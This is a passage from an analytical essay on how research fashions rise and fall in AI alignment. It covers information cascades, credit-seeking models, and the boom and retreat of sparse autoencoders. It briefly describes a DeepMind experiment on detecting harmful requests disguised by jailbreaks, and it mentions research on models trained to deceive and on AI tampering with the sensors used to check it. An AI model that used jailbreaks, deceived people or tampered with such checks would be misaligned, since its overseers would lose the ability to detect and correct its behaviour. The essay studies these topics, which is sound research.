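where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the right answers score $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Older methods usually needed another network to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO saves that expense by comparing the answers with each other.

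The rewards in GRPO can come from an automatic check or from a model of human preferences. In the second case, the developer is doing RLHF with a newer algorithm, so GRPO and RLHF are not direct rivals. Du and colleagues describe the shift in keywords as a move from preferences to verifiable rewards. That is probably right for research on reasoning, but the popularity of GRPO doesn't show that developers stopped training models on human preferences.

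Other evidence suggests that alignment methods didn't follow the curve. Xue and colleagues found that papers on preference alignment, a broader category than RLHF, had passed 200 a year by 2025. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic still mentioned paying workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", or choosing between outputs. Anthropic didn't specify which algorithm used these choices, so it may not have used RLHF in its original form, but the card suggests that human preferences still had a role in making one of the most advanced models.

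RLHF's falling share of papers is thus a poor guide to its use. In 2022 a researcher could write a paper about applying RLHF to a language model, but by 2025 that was ordinary engineering, and reasoning offered more new questions. Linden and Fenn described this loss of attention in mature technologies. The use of RLHF also doesn't follow the full hype cycle, because it never went through a trough.

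### Can anyone see a boom coming?

The hype cycle would be more useful if researchers could tell early on which topics were about to take off. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to do this with four warning signs. A topic had to be new, meaning that it first reached three papers in a year within the previous three years. It also had to have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years and appeared at three or more of the five conferences. The last requirement was between 5 and 300 papers a year, to exclude noise and topics that were already established.

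They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked what happened by 2025. A topic counted as a boom if its yearly number of papers at least tripled.

| | Boomed | Did not boom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The warning signs flagged 19 of the 30 topics that boomed, a recall of 63%. They flagged 71 topics in all, so their precision was 27%. That is double the base rate of 13.5%, but a flagged topic was still unlikely to boom. Predicting that no topic would boom would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the warning signs, though it would have missed every boom. The signs are useful for choosing which topics to read about, but if a student used them to pick a thesis topic, it would fail to boom about three times in four.

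The definition of a boom is also less demanding than it sounds, because the conferences themselves grew. The five conferences together published 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown about 2.3-fold. It could triple by increasing its share by only about a third. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, grew 2.5-fold at its height and counted as a false alarm, although it had slightly outgrown the conferences.

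Interpretability was one of the 11 booms that the warning signs missed. The number of papers on it grew 4.4-fold, but the topic predated 2020 and so did not qualify as new. The narrower topic of mechanistic interpretability was new enough to be flagged in 2025. A researcher could not have used either paper count to predict in 2022 that SAEs were coming, or in 2024 that DeepMind was about to step back from them.

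## Can reasonable researchers follow each other into a weak method?

In theory they can. Two papers from 1992 showed how people who reason correctly, and gain nothing by agreeing with each other, can nearly all make the same mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of 100 people also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, which leaves her with the 51%, so she chooses A as well. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 eat at A, although their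 tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Banerjee mentions researchers who pick a "hot" topic as another possible case of herding. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) spread this way, the number of researchers working on them in 2024 was much weaker evidence for the method than it seemed.

### Two choices are enough

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such a crowd goes wrong. Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each researcher has a private signal, such as a pilot experiment, which is right with probability $p$. She can see earlier researchers' choices but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

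Ann goes first and follows the signal from her pilot. If she adopts the method, Bob infers that her signal was good. If his is good too, he adopts, and if his is bad, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also adopts. Carol knows that Ann's signal was certainly good and Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh a bad signal of her own, so she adopts whatever her signal is. Nobody can infer her signal from her choice, so everyone after her reasons as she did, which is called an information cascade. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did.

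Now suppose the method is bad. Ann gets a misleading signal with probability $1-p$. Bob then adopts if his signal is misleading too, or if it is correct and the coin comes down for adoption. The chance that the two of them start a wrong cascade is

$$(1-p)\left[(1-p)+\frac{p}{2}\right]=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2}.$$

They choose differently with probability $p(1-p)$, because they must receive different signals and the coin must then go against Ann. In that case the next pair faces the same odds. Adding up all the rounds means dividing by $1-p(1-p)$, which gives

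$$P(\text{wrong cascade})=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

If each signal is right 70% of the time, the chance that everyone adopts a weak method is $0.39/1.58$, or about 25%. The chance that everyone rejects a good method is the same.

A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others barely helps her. If 100 researchers could pool their signals and go with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 50,000 tries. They lose nearly all of that advantage because the cascade begins so soon. It has started after two people in 79% of cases, and after ten in more than 99.9%.

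One slightly better-informed person can make matters worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls such a person a fashion leader. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob copies Ann when their signals disagree, rather than tossing a coin. Everyone after him copies her too, so the whole field is wrong 29% of the time. The review notes that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, so junior judges had to commit themselves before they knew what their seniors thought.

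### Why cascades break easily

People in a cascade have little reason to be confident. When $p$ is 0.7, Ann and Bob both adopt a good method with probability 0.595 and a bad one with probability 0.195, so Carol can be about 75% sure that the method is good. A thousand more adoptions wouldn't make her surer, because those after Bob's carry no information. If her own signal is bad, her confidence falls to 57%, but she still adopts.

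But suppose someone publishes a bad result that is as reliable as one private signal. Everyone now starts from 57%, and a researcher whose own pilot also went badly drops to 36%. She rejects the method, and her choice is informative again. A published result that was right only 60% of the time would have been enough.

Other kinds of conformity are more stable. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that when people conform to avoid punishment, or because a shared standard is useful, each new member makes it harder to leave. The same is true of the package of tools Fujimura described, which improves as more laboratories use it. How a boom ends is therefore a clue to what kept it going, because a modest piece of public evidence should be enough to end a pure cascade.

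That prediction assumes people realise how little the crowd knows. Someone who imagines that each of a thousand users tested the method before adopting it will need far more evidence to change her mind.

### A criticism that changed little

Some bad news about SAEs became public at the height of the boom. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, first author of the 2023 review of RLHF's flaws, made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month. In *EIS XIII*, published the same day as the paper, Casper (2024) counted three of the ten as achieved.

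He scored the paper by giving it $1-q$ points for each thing it did and $-q$ for each thing it didn't, where $q$ was the probability he had assigned in advance. The total was −0.74, because his probabilities added up to 3.74 and he counted three achievements. One that he didn't count was a demonstration that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing techniques could. He complained of cherry-picked examples and a lack of baselines, and wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", research that makes a company look safe. But he wrote that SAE research was not misguided. A commenter replied that it was important to know whether the technique worked on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.

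The boom carried on. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its collection of free SAEs, three months later.

This counts somewhat against a pure cascade, but Casper's post was a weak test. He reported no experiment of his own, and anyone who read Anthropic's paper could see which comparisons it lacked. Mild bad news also doesn't end a cascade by itself. It makes people rely on their own evidence again, and if their own results with SAEs looked promising in mid-2024, they would have continued anyway. Many of those results may have looked promising because people hadn't yet compared them with strong baselines.

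### DeepMind's experiment

DeepMind's team provided much stronger evidence in March 2025. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 "out-of-distribution" prompts, which came from different collections and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

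The researchers expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the model's internal activity, so it may pick up cues that only happen to distinguish the training examples. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concepts that mattered.

They found the opposite. On the unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

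The SAEs' reconstructions were part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activity instead of the original, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts. The reconstructions had evidently lost some harm-related information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the test, so SAEs had helped to clean the data on which the linear probe then outperformed them. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to classify prompts with question marks as harmless. However, another group had found flaws of this kind with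 simpler methods.

The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It changed course because other groups had also reported negative results in probing models, steering them and making them forget knowledge, and because successes against proper baselines were rare and mostly in niche settings.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher is 80% confident that SAEs will transform her field, and that each disappointing result is 1.5 times as likely if they won't. One such result lowers her confidence to 73%, which gives her little reason to change projects. Four lower it to 44%, so she now thinks SAEs probably won't transform the field, and she has reached that view without copying anybody.

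This calculation treats the results as independent. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who signed DeepMind's announcement, also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the parallel studies. If the four results overlapped so much that they provided only as much evidence as two independent ones, her confidence would be 64%.

### Marks's objection

Marks thought DeepMind's experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE divided a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Harmful intent could depend on dozens of cues, for example, and a sparse probe has to leave out most of the cues that a linear probe can use. In his view the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and a negative answer would be a disappointment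 for interpretability in general.

Marks preferred tests in which a person uses her understanding of the features. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can find the features that represent gender and remove them, without collecting new data in which gender and profession are unrelated. Marks had worked on a method that did this with SAEs. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on the same task, which made the method's success less impressive.

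Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons, alongside other failed applications, the defects researchers kept finding in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding good uses for them. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to the linear probe, but he thought a large gap suggested either that the SAEs had missed the right concept or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model. He also argued that if SAEs were supposed to be useful, they should be useful for tasks like detecting harmful intent. He agreed that the team could have chosen much better tasks.

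Marks is more convincing on what the experiment shows about SAEs as a way of dividing up a model's activity. Smith and colleagues conceded that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But Nanda is more convincing on the question his team faced, how to spend its time. A team that wants to catch harmful requests has little use for a perfect list of concepts if it can catch nearly all of those requests with fewer resources.

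The two also started with different hopes. In a later comment, Marks wrote that he had always treated SAEs as a rough tool, but recognised that many others had hoped for a complete and accurate account of what a model represents. He agreed that those people probably did need to change their minds substantially. Arthur Conmy, another member of DeepMind's team, had lowered his opinion of interpretability more broadly, not only of SAEs.

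In a pure cascade, people would have nothing to argue about, because their own reading of the evidence would not affect what they did.

### Was the retreat a cascade?

DeepMind's team stepped back from sparse autoencoders because of its own experiment, so it was not part of a cascade, though the people who stepped back afterwards may have been. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso describes DeepMind's announcement as the apparent turning point and thinks opinion then swung too far against the method.

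His own summary shows how this could happen. He writes that DeepMind's team was stopping work on SAEs and moving to probes. In its more cautious announcement, the team said it was stepping back only "for the moment", denied thinking that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, and suggested projects for improving them. Its new directions included interpreting reasoning models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. As the news spread, people could easily have dropped the reasons and caveats and repeated only the choice. A student who hears only that DeepMind has given up on SAEs is in Carol's position, because she would have to read the post to judge the experiment for herself.

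Garriga-Alonso also lists reasons to doubt SAEs that did not come from DeepMind. SAEs still captured only about 80% of the variation in a model's activity. Lee Sharkey's group had given up on them for theoretical reasons and begun to take apart a network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine its computation, instead of its activity. Someone who abandoned SAEs in 2025 could have been responding to any of this.

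Chanin was still testing SAEs in 2026, as were Korznikov and colleagues, who cite DeepMind's announcement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) appeared that November, twenty months after the announcement, and cites several other SAE papers from that year. These papers rule out a complete cascade of rejection, which would have left nobody testing the method. They don't rule out a partial one, since a student who dropped SAEs because DeepMind had done so would not have written a paper about it.

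A retreat could also happen without any bad news. *From boom to bust and back again* (Bettencourt, 2018) simulates people choosing among equally good trends. Each person repeatedly compares her trend with that of someone she meets at random, and switches if the other is growing proportionally faster. A trend that has just gone from 10 people to 20 therefore attracts members of one that has gone from 100 to 110. People also leave a trend for something new if its growth falls below a minimum rate. A dominant trend eventually runs out of people to recruit, so its growth slows and it collapses.

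On a graph, such a collapse would look much like the retreat from SAEs. But people in the simulation leave because growth has slowed, while DeepMind's team gave experimental results as its reason. Bettencourt's account is more plausible for a newcomer who wanted to join the next big thing and no longer thought SAEs were it.

### How researchers differ from people in a queue

The cascade model describes people who see each other's choices and little else, but researchers also publish their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the basic model with a version in which everyone can see all earlier signals. In that version signals accumulate, so enough contrary results overturn any early mistake, and people almost always settle on the right choice. Scientific publishing falls between the two. DeepMind described its experiment in detail, but a student whose SAE project fails may start another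 without publishing the result.

Evidence can also be far more reliable than a typical private signal. According to the review, a crowd cannot stay wrong forever if there is always some chance that the next person will have near-conclusive evidence. The proof against contrast-consistent search (CCS) was evidence of this kind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have faced no comparable proof, so researchers have more room to rely on each other's judgement.

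Researchers can also adopt a method partially. If a team puts a fifth of its time into SAEs, others learn more from that than from a simple decision to adopt or reject them. The review simulates this with evenly spaced options between 0 (rejection) and 1 (full adoption). When signals are right 70% of the time, increasing the options from three to five cuts the typical distance between the crowd's final choice and the best one from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But even 49 options are no better than three if signals are right only 51% of the time.

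The basic model also doesn't let researchers wait. Allowing them to wait may not prevent herding, even though a patient researcher sees more evidence before she commits. When everyone can wait, the person with the best information has the least to gain from waiting and tends to go first. If the others then copy her, as in the fashion-leader case, the field relies on one person's signal.

Easy experiments protect a field only if they are reliable enough to change someone's mind. Anyone can download an SAE and test it, which seems to be the most serious objection to the model, but Carol's case shows why this may not help. She would adopt the method even after a bad result, so she has no reason to spend an afternoon on a test that is right 70% of the time. The test would have to be more than about 75% reliable to affect her decision. The review reaches a similar but more general conclusion,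 that people eventually stop collecting private information if it takes even a little money or effort to get.

In the 1992 paper, someone with unusually good information who comes late in the queue can break a cascade, because she is more inclined than those before her to trust her own signal. DeepMind's experiment was good enough to do this, with thousands of examples, a strong baseline and a team that knew how to train SAEs. The team also differed from people in the basic model, who choose once and never find out how their choice turned out. Its researchers had been working with SAEs for more than a year, and they changed their minds after learning from using the method.

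### Telling a cascade from shared evidence

The shape of a boom can't distinguish a cascade from the null explanation, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions, most directly those of people whose private results disagreed with the crowd. If researchers in 2024 had seen SAEs lose to simple baselines in their own unpublished work and carried on because everyone else was enthusiastic, that would be a cascade. Garriga-Alonso resembles these researchers in supporting SAEs although they didn't help his own research, but he has a reason to discount that experience, since he was studying networks small enough to analyse by hand.

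Regional differences in medical practice are another kind of evidence for herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite sources reporting that surgeons in New England removed tonsils six times as often as surgeons in Sweden in the late 1960s and 1970s. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and local medical opinion was the only explanation anyone could find. If groups with similar patients and the same published research settle on such different practices, they are probably copying their neighbours. Alignment laboratories are harder to compare in this way. Anthropic used SAEs on a large scale in 2026, after DeepMind had stepped back, but the two companies have different models, needs and unpublished results.

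An experiment could test this more cleanly. All the researchers would receive the same tables of SAE results, and half would also learn which laboratories had dropped the method. If that half rated a new SAE project lower than the other half did, they would be giving weight to those laboratories' choices. The 1992 paper similarly suggests that patients who want a second opinion keep the first doctor's opinion from the second doctor.

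The timing of departures from SAE research could also help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came out in February 2025, and DeepMind's announcement followed in March. The announcement contained new results, but the team thought they were too weak on their own to justify a change of direction. So if people who had read the February paper kept working on SAEs, then left in large numbers in the weeks after the announcement, they were probably responding more to DeepMind's decision than to its data. Testing this would require dated records of when people switched, such as project proposals or applications to training programmes, because papers appear months after researchers choose their projects.

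## Does competition for credit crowd a promising method?

Copying others for information draws researchers to a crowded method, but wanting credit can drive them away from it, because they would have to share any credit the method earns. Kitcher (1990) used this idea in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* to argue that ambitious scientists may serve science better than selfless ones.

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagined chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule and agree on which is more promising. If each chemist sensibly picks that one, nobody tries the other, and the community won't find the structure if the favored method fails. Geologists avoided this mistake with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few people, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing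 the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off for du Toit's stubbornness, even if it was unreasonable of him.

### Twenty researchers and two methods

Suppose 20 researchers can each work on method A or method B. With $n$ people working on it, A succeeds with probability $0.8(1-e^{-0.2n})$ and B with probability $0.4(1-e^{-0.2n})$. The first person on A gives it a 15% chance of success, while the fifteenth adds less than one percentage point. If the two methods answer different questions, so that each success counts, the best number on A is

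$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_A-\ln p_B}{2k}=\frac{4+0.69}{0.4}\approx 11.7,$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the ceilings of 0.8 and 0.4, and $k=0.2$ sets how quickly the methods respond to extra people. In whole people, that means 12 on A and 8 on B.

Now suppose that each researcher cares only about credit, which is split equally among everyone on a successful method. With 12 people on A and 8 on B, the expected credit per person is 0.061 of a success on A and 0.040 on B. A researcher on B would expect 0.057 if she switched to A, so she switches. Others follow until A has 15 people and the expected shares are almost equal at 0.051.

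| How the researchers choose | On A | On B | Expected successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone takes the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Everyone seeks an equal share of credit | 15 | 5 | 1.01 |
| A planner finds the best split | 12 | 8 | 1.05 |

Credit-seeking does about 3% worse than the best split, but far better than having everyone take the better method. It falls short of the best split because a newcomer to a method takes most of her credit from colleagues already working on it. When the thirteenth person on A moves there from B, she raises A's chance of success by 1.3 percentage points and lowers B's by 1.8, but she still gains credit by moving.

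Changing how credit is shared can remove the loss. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)Allocating Scientific Credit* showed that equal shares generally lead to a poor allocation of researchers, and that giving credit out of proportion to a project's importance can correct it. In the example, giving one and a half times as much credit for a success with B as for one with A would keep 12 people on A.

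The crowding is worse if both methods answer the same question. Suppose one success is enough, only the first earns credit, and each method is equally likely to come first when both work. The best number of people on A is then 14, but competition for credit leads 18 to choose it, because people on B now risk being beaten by the larger group. The community's chance of getting an answer still falls only slightly, from 82% to 81%.

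### What weakens the brake

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, made the optimistic case in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He explained the rule of rewarding whoever makes a discovery first as a way to spread researchers over programmes so that society benefits most. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he asked how this could go wrong. He uses "herding" to mean that far more researchers join a programme than would be best, for whatever reason, not just imitation.

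He points out that crowding limits the effect of a shared bias but doesn't cancel it. Suppose all 20 researchers think B's ceiling is 0.3 when it is really 0.4. Competition for credit then leads 17 of them to choose A, while the other three stay on B because A is so crowded. The community's expected successes fall to 0.95, and this 9% loss from a modest shared error is larger than the loss from the equal-share rule alone.

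The brake also depends on how much credit people lose when they work in a crowd. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams racing to determine the same protein's structure. The losing team was only 2.6% less likely to publish and about 20% less likely to reach a top journal. Its papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of the business school where Hill works. A runner-up who keeps most of her credit has little reason to avoid a popular topic. If newcomers didn't dilute anyone's credit at all, nobody would have a reason to leave A, even with all 20 people there.

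Kitcher also considers the case where some methods are of little use until enough people work on them. Suppose each method now needs eight people to reach its ceiling, and its chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. All 20 researchers are on A, where each can expect 0.8/20, or 0.04. On Kitcher's formula, one person moving to B alone would give it only a 1.7% chance, so she is better off staying. Four people moving together would give B a 20% chance, or 0.05 each, so they are better off moving. Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit from laboratory heads who take their staff with them when they change direction.

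AI research may have been stuck in this way for decades. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, recount how programs that manipulated symbols by fixed rules had early successes in chess and theorem proving, which drew interest and funding away from neural networks. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had, so a few researchers switching to them could not have shown what the method would eventually do. But the same shortage made symbolic programs a reasonable choice at the time, regardless of any competition for credit.

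### Joining a race or staying out

Kitcher's researchers have to work on A or B. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, let them ignore a big problem and carry on with their ordinary work. Scientist $i$ expects to gain

$$\frac{h_i}{H}(V-xd)-F$$

from joining the race. Here $h_i$ is her "scientific capital", meaning her ability and resources, and $H$ is the total capital of everyone in the race. The winner gets $V$, the racers together give up ordinary work worth $xd$, and each pays an entry cost $F$ for equipment or training.

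In one example from Bergstrom and colleagues, $V$ is 20, $xd$ is 5, $F$ is 4, and three scientists have capital of 10, 5 and 4. If the two strongest join, they can expect to gain 6 and 1, respectively. The third would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Other outcomes are possible, but Bergstrom and colleagues argue that the most plausible one is always that the strongest scientists race and the rest stay out.

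A race for credit may attract too many people or too few. Part of each entrant's chance of winning is taken from her rivals, and she ignores their loss, which favours overcrowding. But the prize may be much smaller than the solution's value to the public, and then too few join.

Publishing partial results can make the second problem worse. In another example, two microbiologists must find the mutations that let a bacterium infect poultry and then work out how the mutations act. If each step earns its own credit, the weaker scientist helps with the first step but drops out before the next, which takes more resources to start and earns less credit. If only the complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end. Society then gains 55.3 units instead of 51.0, even though the scientists don't share their results along the way.

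The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they differ on what people who avoid the popular problem do instead. In Kitcher's example they work on B, so he asks whether researchers are split between the methods in the right proportions. Bergstrom and colleagues assume they return to ordinary work and deduct something from the payoff of anyone who enters the race, so too few people can end up entering. Strevens's pessimistic paper instead drops the assumption that researchers judge the methods without bias. Someone who thinks sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were overcrowded therefore has to say what the extra people would otherwise have done, and whether they misjudged the method or merely shared its credit.

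### Two SAE papers in one autumn

If credit models are right, the history of SAEs should show three patterns. Strong groups that see the same opening should make near-simultaneous discoveries. Researchers should crowd onto methods at least in proportion to how promising the methods seem. And they should leave as each new paper brings less credit.

The two founding SAE papers came out in September and October 2023, which seems to fit the first prediction well, but under the race model such a close finish is unlikely with only two teams. Bergstrom and colleagues assume that a team has the same chance of solving the problem on any given day. If each team needs ten months on average, then when the first finishes, the second still has an average of ten months to go and about a 10% chance of finishing within the next month. With ten teams, the chance that a second one finishes within a month of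 the first is 59%.

A common starting point, the interim report that Lee Sharkey co-wrote, explains the timing better than a race does, although it may have influenced Anthropic only indirectly. Two groups that read the same report and need about the same time to follow it up will finish at about the same time, even if neither cares about being first. Showing that they were racing would require evidence, such as dated drafts or messages, that one team hurried because of the other.

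The variants that followed are better evidence. Researchers could clearly claim credit for a new variant that improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Variants were also cheap to train, and in the race model, lower entry costs bring in weaker competitors. In the example with three scientists, lowering $F$ from 4 to 3 gives the third an expected gain of 0.16, so the third joins. The order of arrival also fits, since large companies produced several of the best-known variants and researchers with small budgets could join once the tools were free. However, the variants were also what Fujimura calls doable problems, so people might have worked on them without trying to beat anyone.

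The example of the two microbiologists may also explain the shortage of practical tests of SAEs that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted in February 2025. A new variant was a publishable first step, and finding out whether SAEs helped with a practical task was a harder second one. If researchers could earn credit for the first step alone, many would stop there.

Nobody has measured perceived promise well enough to test the second prediction. When methods respond quickly to extra people, Kitcher's credit-seekers divide in proportion to the ceilings, so about 13 of the 20 would choose A. In the worked example the methods respond more slowly, and three times as many people choose a method that is only twice as promising. Testing whether SAEs attracted more people than their promise warranted would have required asking researchers in 2024 how they rated the alternatives and counting how many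 worked on each.

The basic race model fits the evidence on exit less well. It predicts that the weakest competitors leave first as a problem's rewards fall, but Google DeepMind's team, one of the best equipped, stepped back while Chanin and others with fewer resources carried on. This is consistent with the model if strong teams have better alternatives. But the team gave poor results as its reason, not the credit available for another SAE paper. It also said that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, the team's own speciality, which is an unlikely way to seek credit, although candour can earn some too.

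### Wentworth's streetlight

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field's incentives had led it to the wrong problems altogether. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are doing the same. His argument has five premises:

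1. A few hard problems stand between humanity and safe superintelligence, and most current work doesn't address them.
2. People can see whether a project produces results much more easily than whether the results matter for survival. Funders and researchers therefore continue with whatever produces results.
3. AI companies prefer safety ideas that are compatible with racing to build more powerful systems.
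4. Newcomers who glimpse a hard problem see no way to begin, turn back to an easier one and find a justification afterwards.
5. Some people can make progress on the hard problems, but they need roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. The field has recruited mostly ordinary science undergraduates through effective altruism clubs at universities.

He concludes that the field should recruit people with that level of skill and let them form a largely separate community.

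Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which doesn't require anyone to chase credit. Wentworth imagines one newcomer who tries to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when it could tamper with the sensors that people use to check. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Another newcomer studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He gets some small results and keeps his funding. Suppose 50 people start on each kind of problem, and each year half of those remaining on the hard one leave, compared with a tenth on the easy one. After three years, about 36 people remain on the easy problem and six on the hard one.

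This process lacks the limit on crowding found in Kitcher's model, where each person working on a crowded method earns less credit, so some leave for the alternative. Here, people working on the alternative earn almost no credit, however few of them there are, because nobody can tell whether they are making progress.

Wentworth acknowledges that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. His case against mainstream research therefore depends on the first premise, which he assumes and leaves to other posts to defend. His evidence for the fifth premise is his own experience, particularly at ILIAD, a theory conference whose participants seemed to him to see ways to make progress on the hard problems. This evidence is weak because a mistaken idea can look promising until someone tests it.

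An organiser of ILIAD, who considered theory neglected and possibly crucial, was among those who objected, calling the blanket dismissal silly. The organiser found SAEs exciting, thought debate was vitally important, and said that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour had probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays had. Another researcher, who also disagreed with much mainstream work, thought it was mainstream for a good reason, because it finds things in real networks and because applying an idea to a real system is one of the main ways to discover that the idea is wrong.

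A third reply was closer to Kitcher's reasoning: mainstream work is valuable, but so many people now do it that one more researcher would contribute more by working on theory. In the worked example, with 15 people on A and five on B, an extra person would add nearly four times as much to B's chance of success as to A's. This position is much easier to defend than Wentworth's because it doesn't require mainstream work to be worthless. It does assume that one more person would help theory progress, which might not be true if theory needs a critical mass of researchers.

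Researchers on both sides accept part of Wentworth's description. One explanation for interpretability's popularity is that it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which are missing from many directions that could matter more for advanced AI. Another is that it teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs, so a newcomer loses little if the research fails. Other researchers doubt that companies fund interpretability for that reason.

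The streetlight story fits SAE variants well, since researchers could improve the variants' scores without making SAEs more useful. It fits contrast-consistent search less well. Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a model knows regardless of what it says, which is a version of the problem that defeated Wentworth's first newcomer. Wentworth would probably say they turned away from the difficulty by assuming that little besides truth would pass their test. But because the method was concrete, other researchers could show exactly why the assumption failed.

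### Counting safety papers

Conference papers seem to support Wentworth. In *Whose Safety?*, which is mainly about how rarely safety research considers racism, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of the safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%.

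The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same even as their share of safety research fell sharply. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so agent foundations went from about six papers to about eight. With two fewer papers in 2020, its share that year would have been 12% instead of 17.6%. Interpretability went from about 19 papers to over 400, though its share also fell. If theorists had been giving up faster than others replaced them, as Wentworth's account might suggest, the number of theory papers should have fallen. Theory's share may have shrunk instead because machine-learning researchers who had never considered agent foundations began to publish on other kinds of safety research.

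The counts also give little sign that the SAE boom crowded out the rest of safety research, since interpretability was losing share to other topics over the same period. SAEs could still have displaced other methods within interpretability, but the counts don't separate those methods. Defenders of the mainstream would have more trouble explaining why only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, when such dangers are a large part of the public case for the field.

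Conference counts miss much alignment research, and they miss some kinds more than others. Silva counted only papers from the conferences' main tracks, which left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Wentworth published his argument on a forum, and Anthropic published its founding SAE paper on its own website. Doctoral students in machine learning need conference papers to get jobs, but a theorist whose readers are on a forum has little reason to take months getting a paper through peer review.

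If one agent-foundations project in ten became a conference paper, compared with one in two for other safety research, the eight papers in 2025 would represent 80 projects and the other 1,274 would represent 2,548. Agent foundations would make up 3% of the projects instead of 0.6% of the papers. The same correction would raise its share in 2020 to about 52%, so undercounting at a constant rate would not explain the decline. Undercounting could explain it only if theorists had become less likely to submit to conferences over those five years, or other researchers more likely to.

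## Are early results from a fashionable method less reliable?

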